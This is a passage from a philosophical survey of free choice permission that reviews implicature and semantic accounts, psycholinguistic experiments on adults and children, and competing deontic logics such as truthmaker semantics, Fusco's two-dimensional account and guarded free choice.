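The calculation also explains why "Ben borrowed the bicycle or the car" doesn't convey that he borrowed both. In the first round, the hearer concludes that he didn't borrow both. In the second round, the hearer can't deny both "the bicycle but not the car" and "the car but not the bicycle", because that would imply that he did. With "may", the two rounds don't conflict, because Ben can have permission to borrow each one without having permission to borrow both.

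Moshe Bar-Lev and Fox proposed a shorter procedure in 2020, called innocent inclusion. The hearer first denies whatever can be denied without an arbitrary choice, which here is only $P(A \wedge B)$, and then accepts all the remaining alternatives that can be true together. $PA$ and $PB$ can both be true, so the hearer accepts both without a second round. With the plain sentence about what Ben borrowed, the two short alternatives can't both be true once the hearer has ruled out his borrowing both, so the hearer adds neither.

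Of these theories, Fox's places the calculation in the grammar, using an unpronounced operator similar to "only", while others leave it to the hearer's reasoning about the speaker. Champollion, Alsop and Grosu combine the two in *Rational Speech Acts meet exhaustification*. On their account, the hidden "only" makes sentences ambiguous, so a speaker who says "Ben may borrow the bicycle" risks being taken to deny him the car. Using the disjunction avoids that risk, and a listener who realises this can infer that both are permitted.

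### Neglecting the empty case

Maria Aloni's 2022 account doesn't use alternatives. It models a hearer as checking a sentence against a set of possibilities. A disjunction "$A$ or $B$" fits the set if we can divide it into two parts, with $A$ true throughout one and $B$ true throughout the other. Ordinary logic allows a part to be empty. If Ben takes the bicycle in every possibility, then "He takes the bicycle or the car" fits, with all the possibilities in the bicycle part and none in the car part. Aloni hypothesizes that people neglect such empty cases when they interpret a sentence.

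If both parts must contain something, then "Ben may borrow the bicycle or the car" holds only when he borrows the bicycle in some acceptable possibilities and the car in others, which is free choice. The prohibition holds only when every acceptable possibility is one where he borrows neither, so both acts are forbidden. Here the hearer doesn't have to divide anything into parts, so neglecting empty parts makes no difference.

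Simon Goldstein's 2019 account predicts a similar pattern in a different way. According to Tieu, Bill and Romoli, in *An experimental investigation of implicature and homogeneity approaches to free choice*, Goldstein builds free choice into the literal meaning and adds a presupposition of homogeneity, which requires that either both acts are permitted or neither is. Given this presupposition, denying that Ben has the choice implies that neither act is permitted. Plural descriptions seem to behave similarly. If two of four trucks are blue, both "The trucks are blue" and "The trucks are not blue" sound wrong.

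Both accounts block the proof that one prohibition yields every prohibition. That proof moved from "Ben may not borrow the car" to "It is not the case that Ben may borrow the bicycle or the car". On Goldstein's account, if Ben may borrow only the bicycle, the disjunctive permission is neither true nor false, so we can't infer its negation. On Aloni's account, too, the failure of free choice isn't enough to make the negated sentence acceptable. But on both accounts, "not" no longer works quite as it does in textbook logic.

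### Timing

People take time to draw implicatures. In experiments by Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck (2004), people judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but false if "some" conveys "not all". Those who answered "false" took longer. If free choice comes from a double implicature, people should need at least as much extra time to infer it.

Chemla and Bott tested this in four experiments. Participants read that the earth was about to be destroyed and that people leaving it could each save one thing. Zoologists could save living creatures and engineers could save artificial objects. Participants then judged sentences like "Beverly-the-engineer is allowed to save a hammer or a lion". That sentence is true on the weak literal reading and false on the free choice reading, because engineers may save hammers but not lions.

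In the first experiment, the 44 people included in the analysis could choose either reading. They gave the free choice answer 66% of the time, and these answers were on average 104 milliseconds faster than the literal ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval excluded a delay of more than 87 milliseconds for free choice answers. Bott and Noveck had found a delay of about 600 milliseconds in a comparable experiment on "some".

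When people can choose how to interpret a sentence, it is hard to tell a considered reading from a mistake. In the second experiment, Chemla and Bott therefore trained one group to give the free choice answer and another to give the literal answer by marking responses correct or incorrect. Both groups were about 95% accurate on the critical sentences, and the free choice group was significantly faster.

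In the third experiment, Chemla and Bott tested both kinds of inference on the same 44 students. For the scalar part, the students read about a virus that infected only males and killed no birds. "Some eagles were saved" was then literally true, but false if it meant that not all were. Compared with control sentences, the scalar inference slowed the students down, but the free choice inference didn't. Without the controls, the difference between the two tasks was not significant in this experiment alone, but it was when the researchers used the free choice data from the second experiment.

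Finally, they varied the time available to respond. Participants gave free choice answers 72% of the time when they had 1,000 milliseconds and 70% of the time when they had 3,000. Accuracy on the controls dropped with the short deadline, so it did make the task harder. In Bott and Noveck's corresponding experiment, the short deadline had cut the rate of scalar implicatures from 44% to 28%.

This fits Aloni's hypothesis fairly well, since a person who accepts the hammer-or-lion sentence has to allow for an empty lion part, and that should be the harder reading. Chemla and Bott are more cautious about speed. They think free choice may slow people down slightly in a way they failed to detect, and they base their argument on the contrast with "some".

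They also suggest a defence of the implicature theory. Perhaps the reasoning is quick, and people spend the extra time finding the alternatives. To get from "some" to "not all", one has to think of the word "all", which the speaker didn't use. The alternatives for free choice are already in the sentence, since the speaker mentioned both the hammer and the lion.

### Children

Young children often fail to draw scalar implicatures, so if free choice is an implicature, we would expect them to miss it too. In *Children’s knowledge of free choice inferences and scalar implicatures*, Tieu, Romoli and colleagues tested 22 Mandarin-speaking children between about three and a half and just under five. In one story, an owl tells Kung Fu Panda that he may push only the green car in a race. A puppet then tells Panda the rule as "Kung Fu Panda may push the green car or the orange car", and the child says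 whether the puppet is right. The children rejected sentences of this kind on 80 of 88 trials, or 91%.

They were much more tolerant of false scalar implicatures. When the red mermaid had found both a white shell and a blue shell, they mostly accepted "The red mermaid found a white shell or a blue shell". They also mostly accepted that Winnie the Pooh "may" eat a green pepper when the rule was that he must. Across both types of sentence, they rejected only 16 of 88 (18%).

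The researchers first suggested, much as Chemla and Bott had, that children can use an alternative if the sentence they hear contains it. To test this, they used free choice sentences that don't contain the alternatives. Fifteen English-speaking children in Sydney, aged four to six, heard stories in which, for example, Lucy could hold the big rabbits but not the medium or small ones. The puppet said, "Lucy was allowed to hold any rabbit!" On the implicature theory, the alternatives concern particular groups of rabbits, none of which the puppet mentioned, so the children should have struggled. But they rejected the sentences 95% of the time.

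Tieu and colleagues then revised the hypothesis to say that children can use alternatives that they don't have to look up in their mental dictionary. The story had already supplied the groups of rabbits. The new version is consistent with both experiments, but it needs its own test because the second experiment had counted against the first version. They suggest testing its prediction that children should be able to infer from "Every student took syntax or semantics" that some students took each.

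The results of the first experiment could also be explained by children misunderstanding the words. A child who took "or" to mean "and" would reject the sentence about the cars and accept the one about the shells. A child might similarly take "any" to mean "every". The researchers checked this with negative sentences such as "Emily didn't feed any giraffes", on which the children were 87% correct, but the researchers acknowledge that a child could understand "any" one way after "not" and another way after "allowed".

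### When only one of the two is permitted

The theories also disagree about cases where only one of the two acts is permitted. Suppose Angie may buy a boat but not a car. On the implicature theory, "Angie is allowed to buy the boat or the car" is literally true but has a false implicature, while "Angie is not allowed to buy the boat or the car" is false. On Goldstein's theory, both sentences are neither true nor false, and Aloni's account also predicts that they have a similar status. An earlier proposal by Chris Barker treats free choice as part of the literal meaning and the double prohibition as an implicature, so it predicts the opposite contrast, with the positive sentence false and the negative one true but misleading.

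Tieu, Bill and Romoli tested these predictions by asking adults to reward a puppet's guesses with a small strawberry if they were totally wrong, a large one if they were totally right, and a medium one for anything in between. In the first experiment, 60 people judged sentences about what Angie was allowed to buy and another 60 judged plain disjunctions about what she would buy. The first group mostly gave medium strawberries to both the positive and the negative sentence. Responses to the plain disjunctions differed markedly between positive and negative sentences, as the implicature theory predicts. A second experiment, again with 120 people, replaced the plain disjunctions with "Angie is allowed to buy the boat" in situations where she had to buy it, and found the same contrast.

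But participants often gave a medium strawberry even when the puppet's sentence was false. In the first experiment, "Nina is allowed to buy the peach and the carrot" earned one about 86% of the time when Nina was allowed to buy only the peach. Participants apparently gave the puppet credit for being half right, which could also explain the result for Angie, who was allowed to buy one of the two things mentioned. The researchers therefore trained participants in a further experiment not to reward half-truths, which made them do it less, and in the last experiment compared "any" with "some", using displays of nine objects. The difference between free choice and ordinary implicatures appeared in all four experiments.

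I take it that this is the hardest result for a simple implicature theory to accommodate.

It is not decisive, because "Angie is not allowed to buy the boat or the car" can also mean that one of the two is forbidden, and someone torn between the readings might choose a medium strawberry. The researchers also describe how a recent proposal by Émile Enguehard and Emmanuel Chemla about where implicatures can occur might reconcile the implicature theory with their results.

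### Negative free choice

"Ben is not required to clean the bicycle and oil the chain" seems to have a free choice reading, on which he isn't required to do either. If free choice were a law of logic, the inference to that reading would have to be valid. If permission is defined as the absence of a contrary obligation, $\neg O(A \wedge B)$ is equivalent to $P(\neg A \vee \neg B)$, from which free choice yields $P\neg A$ and $P\neg B$. But intuitions about this inference are much less clear than about ordinary free choice. Fox accepts it, and Goldstein denies that it exists. In a 2009 experiment, Chemla found that people endorsed ordinary free choice about 90% of the time and the negative version about 60% of the time, but he had no baseline for how often people endorse inferences that a sentence doesn't support.

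Marty and colleagues supplied the baselines. The analysis of their first experiment included 45 people, who saw pictures of two foods with symbols showing whether a child was allowed, forbidden or required to buy each one. They judged whether a sentence described the picture well. The crucial picture for the negative inference showed one food that Sam had to buy and one that was optional. "It is not required that Sam buys the popsicle and the avocado" is literally true of that picture, but describes it badly if it conveys that neither food is required. The researchers compared responses to this pairing with responses to the same sentence beside other pictures and to other sentences beside the same picture.

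A second experiment used "both the popsicle and the avocado", because people might otherwise reject the sentence by treating the two foods as a plural, like the trucks. The new wording made a considerable difference, but some evidence for negative free choice remained. Across the experiments, the inference was real but far less robust than ordinary free choice. The third experiment included ordinary implicatures for comparison. People inferred "not required" from "permitted" about a third of the time, and "permitted" from "not required" about half the time.

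A theory that derives both kinds of free choice in the same way, whether as implicatures or as part of the meaning, has to explain why ordinary free choice is so much stronger than negative free choice. Marty and colleagues favour a hybrid view, on which ordinary free choice is part of the meaning and negative free choice is an implicature. On that view, if you tell Ben that he may borrow the bicycle or the car, you have said that he may borrow each. If you tell him that he needn't clean the bicycle and oil the chain, you have only suggested that he may skip whichever he likes.

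## Which logics of permission block the unwanted inferences, and at what price?

If free choice is part of what "may" means, a logic of permission has to validate it without also implying that Ben may burn down Ana's house. Given the triviality proofs, such a logic can't keep upward closure, and if it keeps replacement of logical equivalents, it has to accept the strengthening inference, including the river example. It can avoid strengthening by giving up replacement or by restricting free choice to some disjunctions. Logicians have tried each of these options and disagree mostly about which loss is easiest to accept.

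### Every way of doing it is acceptable

Passengers can board a plane through different doors and at different times. Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015), in *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*, call boarding an act type and each particular way of carrying it out a token. For some permissions, though not for all, they defend the strong reading of "permitted", which they call the "open reading":

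$$PA \text{ is true if and only if every token of type } A \text{ is acceptable}$$

Free choice follows directly from the open reading. If Ann may board through the front door or the back door, every way of boarding through either door is acceptable, so every way of using the front door is acceptable, and likewise the back. Anglberger and colleagues add that anyone who accepts free choice without exceptions must also accept the open reading. An act type is equivalent to the disjunction of all its tokens, so by free choice, permission for the type implies permission for each token.

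On the open reading, the Ross inference fails because selling the bicycle is an unacceptable way of borrowing or selling it. But strengthening, the step from $PA$ to $P(A \wedge B)$, becomes valid again. Borrowing the bicycle and riding it into the river is a way of borrowing it, so permission to borrow it implies permission to do both. Von Wright noted in 1968 that this step and its converse, from $P(A \wedge B)$ to $PA$, are both valid, but "valid for different concepts of permission". The open reading validates the first, and weak permission validates the second.

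Strengthening is harmless here in the sense that it never leads from a true permission to a false one. If riding into the river is unacceptable, then not every way of borrowing the bicycle is acceptable, and "Ben may borrow the bicycle" was already false. The problem is that hardly any short permission is true. An airline that permits boarding doesn't permit boarding without a boarding pass or with an oversized bag, so "Passengers may board" is false here too.

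Anglberger and colleagues reply that "permission requires circumscription". If some way of borrowing the bicycle is unacceptable, then either Ana really permitted borrowing it and keeping it out of the river, or her rules need revising. This answer is fair when someone can write down the whole description. In game theory, for instance, a strategy already specifies everything a player will do, and one can say that each strategy is permitted unless it is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy would leave the player better off whatever happens. But nobody could list everything Ana meant to exclude. Researchers who model actions have a similar difficulty, the "qualification problem", in stating sufficient conditions for an action to be possible.

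On the open reading, if any act is permitted, then so is an impossible one, since an act with no tokens has no unacceptable tokens. Anglberger and colleagues consider this odd but harmless, because nobody can make use of the permission. In their example, one of them is driving on a stretch of the German Autobahn that has no speed limit, and he is permitted to go faster than 90 kilometres an hour even though his car can't.

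### Obligation as the weakest permission

Under the open reading, a permission gives a sufficient condition for staying within the rules, so an obligation naturally gives a necessary one. Anglberger and colleagues propose a stronger condition, that an act type is obligatory only if it is itself permitted and every other permitted type entails it. This makes an obligation the weakest permission the agent has. They argue for this with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Suppose a passer-by ought to save the child, but also has the weaker permission to save the child or keep his shoes dry. On the open reading, he may then keep his shoes dry and let the child drown, which is absurd.

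This blocks the Ross inference for obligation, but it also makes any two obligations necessarily equivalent. In effect, each person has only one obligation, which is to do everything required. If Ben must return the bicycle and must also feed Ana's cat, then neither is his obligation in this logic, though doing both may be. The logic also gives up the usual rule that an act is obligatory if omitting it isn't permitted. The passer-by has no obligation to take his shoes off before wading in, yet keeping them on isn't permitted, because one way of keeping them on is to walk away.

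The basic system requires only that whatever is obligatory be the weakest permission. In *Obligation as Weakest Permission*, Van De Putte axiomatised the stronger version, in which the weakest permission is also always obligatory. He also corrected an earlier claim about that version by showing that it is compact, which means that any conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them.

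### Permissions with exceptions

As a second reply, Anglberger and colleagues suggest treating a permission as a rule that has exceptions, without listing them. They recommend the open reading as a default, to be refined when an exceptional case turns up. For example, someone who says that you may donate part of your salary each month is not allowing you to donate it and then steal the same amount from your neighbour.

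In *Free choice permission is strong permission*, Asher and Bonevac (2005) had already built exceptions into the logic. They observe that free choice inferences are defeasible, and they express strong permission with a modal conditional in a nonmonotonic logic, where further information can cancel a conclusion. Roughly, "Ben may borrow the bicycle" becomes "If Ben borrows the bicycle, that is all right", with "if" used as it is in everyday speech. "If you strike this match, it will light" doesn't imply "If you soak this match and strike it, it will light". Likewise, permission to borrow the bicycle no longer guarantees permission to borrow it and ride it into the river.

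But everyday conditionals don't guarantee free choice either. "If Ben takes the bicycle or the car, that is all right" could be true because he would take the bicycle, even if taking the car is not all right. So Ben may infer free choice only until he learns something that defeats the inference. This matches how people treat such permissions, but Ben has to know about the exceptions before he can rely on the logic.

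Chris Barker's *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning* keeps the conditional but changes the underlying logic to linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof must use exactly once. "If $A$, then all is well" then doesn't entail "if $A$ and $B$, then all is well", because $B$ would go unused. This blocks strengthening and also handles the example of the apple and the pear.

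Dong similarly keeps the open reading but gives up the rule that whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add others. Since a logic without this rule proves rather little, Dong then looks for a restricted version to put back. Both approaches give up classical logic, which is a large change to make for one word. In linear logic, for example, "$A$ and $A$" is not equivalent to $A$, although that may be right for sentences about cookies.

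### Exact verifiers

To derive strengthening from free choice, we replaced "Ben borrows the bicycle" with the longer sentence about the river. The two sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so no truth condition stated only in terms of worlds can distinguish them. Kit Fine argues in *Permission and possible worlds* (2014) that no possible-worlds account of the truth conditions of permissions can be correct if permissions are to guide action.

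Truthmaker semantics replaces worlds with states, which can be as small as one likes. An exact verifier of a sentence is a state that makes it true and contains nothing irrelevant to it. Federico Faroldi's example in *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional* is that Italy's being boot-shaped is an exact verifier of "Italy is boot-shaped", but Italy's being boot-shaped and generally sunny is not, because the weather is irrelevant to that sentence.

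Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher (2016) apply this idea to permission in *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation*. They give each act a sphere of permissibility, which contains the acts it makes permissible. An act makes $PA$ true if every exact verifier of $A$ is in the act's sphere. We can treat Ana's saying yes as such an act and call whatever is in its sphere acceptable.

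Three small states are enough to show how this works:

- $b$: Ben borrows the bicycle.
- $r$: Ben rides it into the river.
- $k$: Ben keeps it out of the river.

States can combine, so $b + r$ is the state of borrowing the bicycle and riding it into the river. A state verifies a conjunction if it combines a verifier of one half with a verifier of the other, and it verifies a disjunction if it verifies either half. Let $A$ be "Ben borrows the bicycle" and $B$ be "Ben rides it into the river", so $k$ verifies $\neg B$. Suppose that $b$ and $b + k$ are acceptable and $b + r$ is not.

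| Sentence | Exact verifiers | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $b$ | yes |
| $A \wedge B$ | $b + r$ | no |
| $A \wedge \neg B$ | $b + k$ | yes |
| $(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge \neg B)$ | $b + r$ and $b + k$ | no |

The first and last sentences are logically equivalent, but only the first is permitted, so replacement fails. Strengthening fails too, since $A$ is permitted and $A \wedge B$ isn't. Free choice holds, because if every verifier of a disjunction is acceptable, so is every verifier of each disjunct. The Ross inference fails for the same reason as on the open reading. Selling the bicycle would verify "Ben borrows it or sells it", and selling it is unacceptable.

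This is the pattern we wanted, but we got it a bit too easily. In the model, $b + k$ was acceptable because we stipulated it. If we had put it outside the sphere, $PA$ would still have been true. Ben would then have permission to borrow the bicycle, but he could not borrow it without doing something unacceptable, since he must either ride it into the river or keep it out. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to explain how permissions guide action. One could fill it by requiring every acceptable state to have at least one acceptable completion, but Ben would still not know from his permission which completion that was.

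What a permission covers also depends on what counts as a verifier. Suppose Ben wants to borrow the bicycle on a Tuesday. If borrowing it on Tuesday is an exact verifier of "Ben borrows the bicycle", then Ana's permission covers it. If borrowing it on Tuesday is instead a combination of borrowing the bicycle and a separate state about the day, her permission leaves open whether he may do so. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and the truth condition for permission is compatible with either.

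Some harmless upward inferences are also blocked. For example, the ex-smoker who may bring in cigarettes and liquor can't conclude that he may bring in the liquor unless we add that every part of an acceptable state is acceptable.

For obligation, by contrast, an act makes $OA$ true if *some* exact verifier of $A$ is in the act's sphere of requirements. Given the same treatment of "or", Ross's original inference is then valid, since a required state that verifies "You post the letter" also verifies "You post it or burn it". Faroldi's own logic blocks the inference because $A \rightarrow (A \vee B)$, the first step of the usual derivation, is not one of its theorems.

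### The dispute over hyperintensionality

Giving up replacement makes permission hyperintensional. Sven Ove Hansson thought the drawbacks of this would probably be too great, as Faroldi acknowledges. Faroldi offers two arguments for doing it anyway. The first is meant to be a straightforward proof that keeping replacement leads to a falsehood. The second is that giving it up deals with Ross's paradox, the Good Samaritan, free choice and several other puzzles together, which makes for a simpler theory than patching each one separately.

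Faroldi also discusses sentences like "The pope shakes hands with Shakira", which is true whenever Shakira shakes hands with the pope. But an obligation on the pope to shake her hand is not an obligation on Shakira. Attaching an agent to each obligation could explain this without hyperintensionality, though Faroldi thinks that approach complicates the framework without making it more general.

Daniela Glavaničová has argued for the same conclusion from an analogy with knowledge and belief, which most people agree are hyperintensional. Svoboda, in *Are Deontic Modals Hyperintensional?*, tests the analogy on pairs of arguments. Here is one:

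1. No one is allowed to drive any motor vehicle on Bolzano Road.
2. Any electric pick-up is a motor vehicle.
3. So Jim is not allowed to drive an electric pick-up on Bolzano Road.

No policeman would hesitate to draw this inference. But if Jim believes that he didn't drive any motor vehicle on Bolzano Road, it doesn't follow that he believes he didn't drive an electric pick-up there, since he may not know what a pick-up is. Similarly, if Jim ought to visit all his cousins and Tim is one of them, then Jim ought to visit Tim, but Jim can believe that he has visited all his cousins without believing that he has visited Tim. In the last example, "No one is allowed to draw a square on this blackboard" seems plainly inconsistent with "Tom may draw a regular quadrilateral on the blackboard", and Svoboda doubts that a hyperintensional logic can explain why.

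His general complaint is that it is easy to avoid paradoxes by allowing fewer inferences. The safest logic would validate no inferences, and it would be useless. A logic should avoid the paradoxes while still validating as many intuitively good arguments as it can.

Svoboda is right about the standard, but a hyperintensionalist can meet it in these cases. The first two arguments are valid if we read the general premise as being about each vehicle, or each cousin, separately: for every motor vehicle, no one is allowed to drive *it*. We can then apply the premise to a particular pick-up before we get to the word "allowed", so we never have to exchange anything inside the permission. (Svoboda's formalisation of the cousins puts "all" inside the obligation, which is what makes the argument look hard to validate.)

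Faroldi's logic is hyperintensional, but sentences that are equivalent in its own, stricter sense remain interchangeable. In the blackboard example, the same drawings verify "Tom draws a square" and "Tom draws a regular quadrilateral", so these sentences should count as equivalent, unlike the short and long sentences about the bicycle.

If we accept this reply, we can no longer use ordinary logic alone to determine which descriptions are interchangeable. We need a theory of verifiers first. Faroldi similarly concedes that dropping replacement from the rules makes the free choice inference acceptable but doesn't explain why people draw it, which requires a semantics. He had the same objection to Lou Goble, who had restricted replacement to what Goble called analytic equivalents without giving a semantic explanation of them. Anglberger and Korbmacher (2020), in *Truthmakers and Normative Conflicts*,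 have since provided a truthmaker semantics for Goble's logic BDL, which tolerates conflicting obligations.

It is also an open question, and a wider one, whether facts that obtain in the same possible worlds are the same fact. Fine and Williamson (2026) debated this in March 2026. Intensionalists, who hold that such facts are the same, could still think that permissions depend on descriptions, since permissions depend partly on what people say. But they couldn't explain the difference by saying that the two sentences about the bicycle describe different facts.

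### Permission that depends on what you do

If you offer a guest gin or whiskey, she may have whiskey, but you haven't offered her both. Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, builds this restriction into the inference. If you may do $A$ or $B$, then you may do $B$ if you don't do $A$, and you may do $A$ if you don't do $B$.

She makes the same proposal for "ought", and supports it with an example from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Suppose that Ralph ought to pay back his loan, and that he may go to the movies. It doesn't seem to follow that he ought to pay back his loan or go to the movies. So the Ross inference doesn't seem to sound bad only because burning the letter is forbidden, as many people think. Fusco's explanation is that if you ought to do $A$ or $B$ and you don't do $A$, then you ought to do $B$, and Ralph doesn't acquire a duty to go to the movies by failing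 to pay. In contrast, a host with a bad cold who ought to cancel or postpone her party ought to postpone it if she doesn't cancel it. Fusco's principle is like the one that Lindström combined with closure, but with "ought" in place of "may" at the end.

On this view, what someone ought to do or is allowed to do can depend on what she does. Fusco models this with an example from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. At a spa, you can choose aromatherapy or a body-wrap, and whichever you choose will then seem obviously better. In each of the two possible futures, only the treatment you have is ideal.

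Within each future, Fusco keeps the standard truth condition, so an act is permissible if it happens in at least one world that is ideal relative to that future. It is harder to say which acts are permissible before you have chosen. If an act must be permissible in every future, then neither treatment qualifies, although it seems that neither choice would be wrong. Fusco instead uses Richard Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable decision, one that still looks best assuming you have made it. Both treatments pass this test, so both are permissible.

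The other half of the theory concerns "or". A two-dimensional semantics evaluates a sentence at a pair of worlds. The first is the world we treat as actual, which can affect what the sentence means. The second is the world where we check whether the sentence, with that meaning, is true. In a future where Ben takes only the bicycle, "Ben takes the bicycle or the car" contributes just "Ben takes the bicycle" to a sentence with "may", and in a future where he takes only the car, it contributes "Ben takes the car". When the two worlds are the same, this "or" gives the same result as the ordinary "or", so it changes only sentences with words like "may" and "ought".

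The inferences now go as follows:

- Free choice holds. If "Ben may take the bicycle or the car" is true whatever he does, then the bicycle is permissible in the futures where he takes it, and the car in the futures where he takes that. Nothing follows about taking both.
- The Ross inference fails. In a future where Ben sells the bicycle, "Ben may borrow it or sell it" requires that selling it be permissible there, and it isn't.
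- Strengthening fails. Some ideal world has Ben borrowing the bicycle, but none has him borrowing it and riding it into the river.

This works only if replacement fails somewhere. It fails for the longer sentence about the river, since in a river future that sentence contributes "Ben borrows the bicycle and rides it into the river", which is not permissible. More generally, *A Two-Dimensional Logic for Two Paradoxes of Deontic Modality* (2020), which gives axioms for Fusco's logic, describes the usual laws of "or" as a priori but not necessary on this account. We can know without checking the facts that if Ben borrows the bicycle, then he borrows it or sells it. But we can't apply this law inside "may", because there the sentence is no longer tied to the world we treat as actual.

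This is less drastic than giving up replacement everywhere, since only sentences with "or" cause trouble. The ex-smoker may still drink liquor, at least within any one future. The theory also fits the dinner guest who may eat or talk but not both at once. Only eating is ideal in the futures where she eats, and only talking in those where she talks, so the conflict that Governatori and Rotolo found in her case disappears.

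Free choice needs restrictions, though. Suppose the car has broken down and Ben can't take it. Then in every future open to him he cycles or walks, so the disjunction never contributes "Ben takes the car", and Ana's sentence can be true without the car being permitted. The inference therefore depends on Ben's abilities as well as on what Ana said, though one might not mind this, since he can't take the car anyway.

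Another drawback of Fusco's account comes from Hare and Hedden's second spa, which offers abdominal acupuncture and bee-sting therapy. Whichever you choose, the other would have been ideal, so neither choice is ratifiable. Standard deontic logic guarantees that something is always permitted, but Fusco's account can't guarantee this for someone who has yet to choose. Perhaps that is the truth about such dilemmas, but it is a substantial commitment for a theory of "or" and "may".

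In *Agential Free Choice*, Fusco (2020) extends the account to the "can" of ability, as in "Ben can ride a bicycle or drive a car". If the extension works, it supports the theory, since, as we saw, free choice isn't confined to permission.

### Free choice with a guard

Governatori and Rotolo leave "or" alone and weaken the free choice principle. The obvious way is to let Ben infer each permission as long as neither act is forbidden. But if "permitted" just means "not forbidden", then the condition already contains the conclusion, and the principle says nothing. So *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* states two axioms using its separate operators for weak permission, $P_w$, and strong permission, $P_s$:

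$$(P_s(A \vee B) \wedge O\neg A) \rightarrow P_s B$$

$$(P_s(A \vee B) \wedge P_w A \wedge P_w B) \rightarrow (P_s A \wedge P_s B)$$

If one of the two is forbidden, we may infer permission for the other. If neither is forbidden, we may infer both.

With longer lists, we have to apply the axioms in the right order. Suppose Ana's note lets Ben take the bicycle, the car, the scooter, the van or the skateboard, while other rules forbid him the car, the scooter and the van. We first use the first axiom to remove the forbidden vehicles one at a time, until only "the bicycle or the skateboard" remains. From the second axiom, we can then infer that he may take each of those. Governatori and Rotolo reject a quicker rule that would strike out some forbidden items and permit everything left. Under that rule, we could strike out only the car and the scooter, and conclude that Ben may take the van, even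 though it is forbidden.

In this approach, a strong permission is true when the set of worlds where the permitted proposition holds is on a neighbourhood model's list, whether or not every way of making the proposition true is acceptable. The axioms restrict which sets can be on the list but don't require the list to be upward closed, so the Ross inference from permission of $A$ to permission of $A \lor B$ fails. Governatori and Rotolo also have a reason to reject the inference that doesn't depend on the paradoxes, which is that a strong permission should come from explicit norms. If the only permissive norm in a legal system permits $A$, no norm or combination of norms mentions $B$, so the system shouldn't yield a strong permission of $A \lor B$.

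They keep replacement, noting that without it an obligation to do $A$ or $B$ would not logically conflict with an obligation to do neither. But replacement still turns "Ben borrows the bicycle" into "Ben borrows the bicycle and rides it into the river, or borrows it and keeps it out of the river." This works fairly well if riding it into the river is forbidden, because the first axiom then removes the forbidden half and leaves Ben with a strong permission to borrow the bicycle and keep it out of the river. The logic itself thus produces the circumscribed permission that Anglberger and colleagues said Ana must have had in mind.

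This approach works only if the prohibitions are themselves suitably closed. For example, a rule against riding bicycles into rivers has to imply a prohibition on borrowing this bicycle *and* riding it into the river, which requires inheritance for obligation. The approach allows this because it doesn't require a weaker logic of obligation, but it then relies on closure for prohibitions instead of permissions.

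The result is less good where nothing is forbidden. Ana never mentioned the bell, but as long as neither ringing it nor leaving it alone is forbidden to someone who borrows the bicycle, the second axiom gives Ben a strong permission to borrow the bicycle and ring the bell. The same goes for any other detail that no rule forbids. Strengthening therefore returns in a limited form, and strong permission covers details that no explicit norm mentions. This seems right as advice to Ben, who has to fill in the details somehow, but it fits badly with the idea that led Governatori and Rotolo to reject the Ross inference.

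To use the second axiom, one also has to establish that neither act is forbidden. In practice, people just check that they don't know of any prohibition. Default logic captures this with rules that each have a prerequisite, some justifications and a conclusion. One may draw the conclusion if one can prove the prerequisite and can't prove the negation of any justification. Guarded free choice would have "Ben may take the bicycle or the car" as its prerequisite, "The car is not forbidden" as its justification and "Ben may take the car" as its conclusion.

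Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, build a proof system in which norms are rules of this general kind, without operators such as $O$ and $P$. Each line of a proof carries two sets of conditions for the norm to apply, one for what must follow from the premises and one for what must not. For instance, a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night, has "It is night" among the things that must not follow. They also cite Plato's example of someone who ought to return a borrowed weapon unless its owner has since gone mad.

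Conflicting defaults can produce several sets of conclusions, called extensions, each reached by applying as many rules as consistency allows. Piazza and Sabatini adopt the "credulous" policy of accepting whatever is in at least one extension. They think a sceptical policy would rule out too many genuine obligations. Governatori and Rotolo are sceptical, so if one norm permits something and another forbids it, they draw neither conclusion until they know which norm is stronger.

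Suppose the dinner guest has one default that lets her eat if she isn't talking, and another that lets her talk if she isn't eating. She eats in one extension and talks in another, but she doesn't do both in any extension. The credulous policy therefore endorses each option without endorsing the combination, which matches the etiquette as we understood it. But it would also endorse both sides of a real conflict between norms, so someone who wants to know whether she is about to break a rule may prefer the sceptical policy.

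In any default system, Ben's conclusions are only as reliable as his knowledge of the rules. If he learns tomorrow that the insurance forbids him to drive the car, he has to withdraw the permission he inferred today.

The table sets the main versions of these approaches beside standard deontic logic.

| Approach | Ross inference | Free choice | Strengthening | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
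| Standard deontic logic | valid | fails | fails | free choice |
| Every way is acceptable | fails | valid | valid | the truth of most short permissions |
| Every exact verifier is acceptable | fails | valid | fails | replacement of logical equivalents |
| Permission depends on the choice | fails | valid for options that are open | fails | replacement inside "may" for sentences with "or"; the guarantee that something is permitted |
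| Guarded free choice | fails | valid for what is not forbidden | valid for what is not forbidden | upward closure for strong permission; unrestricted free choice |

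## Can two names for the same thing be exchanged inside a permission?

Suppose Ben may borrow Ana's bicycle, which, unknown to either of them, is the most valuable thing in the house. Whether he may therefore borrow the most valuable thing in the house depends on whether "it is permitted that" is referentially transparent. A better theory of "or" and "and" won't answer this question, because it has nothing to do with those words.

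### A person's duties under any description

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda thought that deontic operators are transparent. "A man's obligations are his regardless of his characterizations", he wrote. Parent and Pichler defend his thesis with this argument:

1. It ought to be that the Pope blesses the pregnant woman.
2. Jose is the Pope.
3. So it ought to be that Jose blesses the pregnant woman.

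If the Pope ought to bless the pregnant woman and Jose is the Pope, Jose can't avoid the duty by saying that it is the Pope's and not his. Likewise, if Marie is the pregnant woman, then it ought to be that the Pope blesses Marie. In everyday talk about what someone ought to do, people switch freely between "Jose", "the Pope" and "the successor of St Peter". Parent and Pichler argue that this would be impossible if "ought" were opaque.

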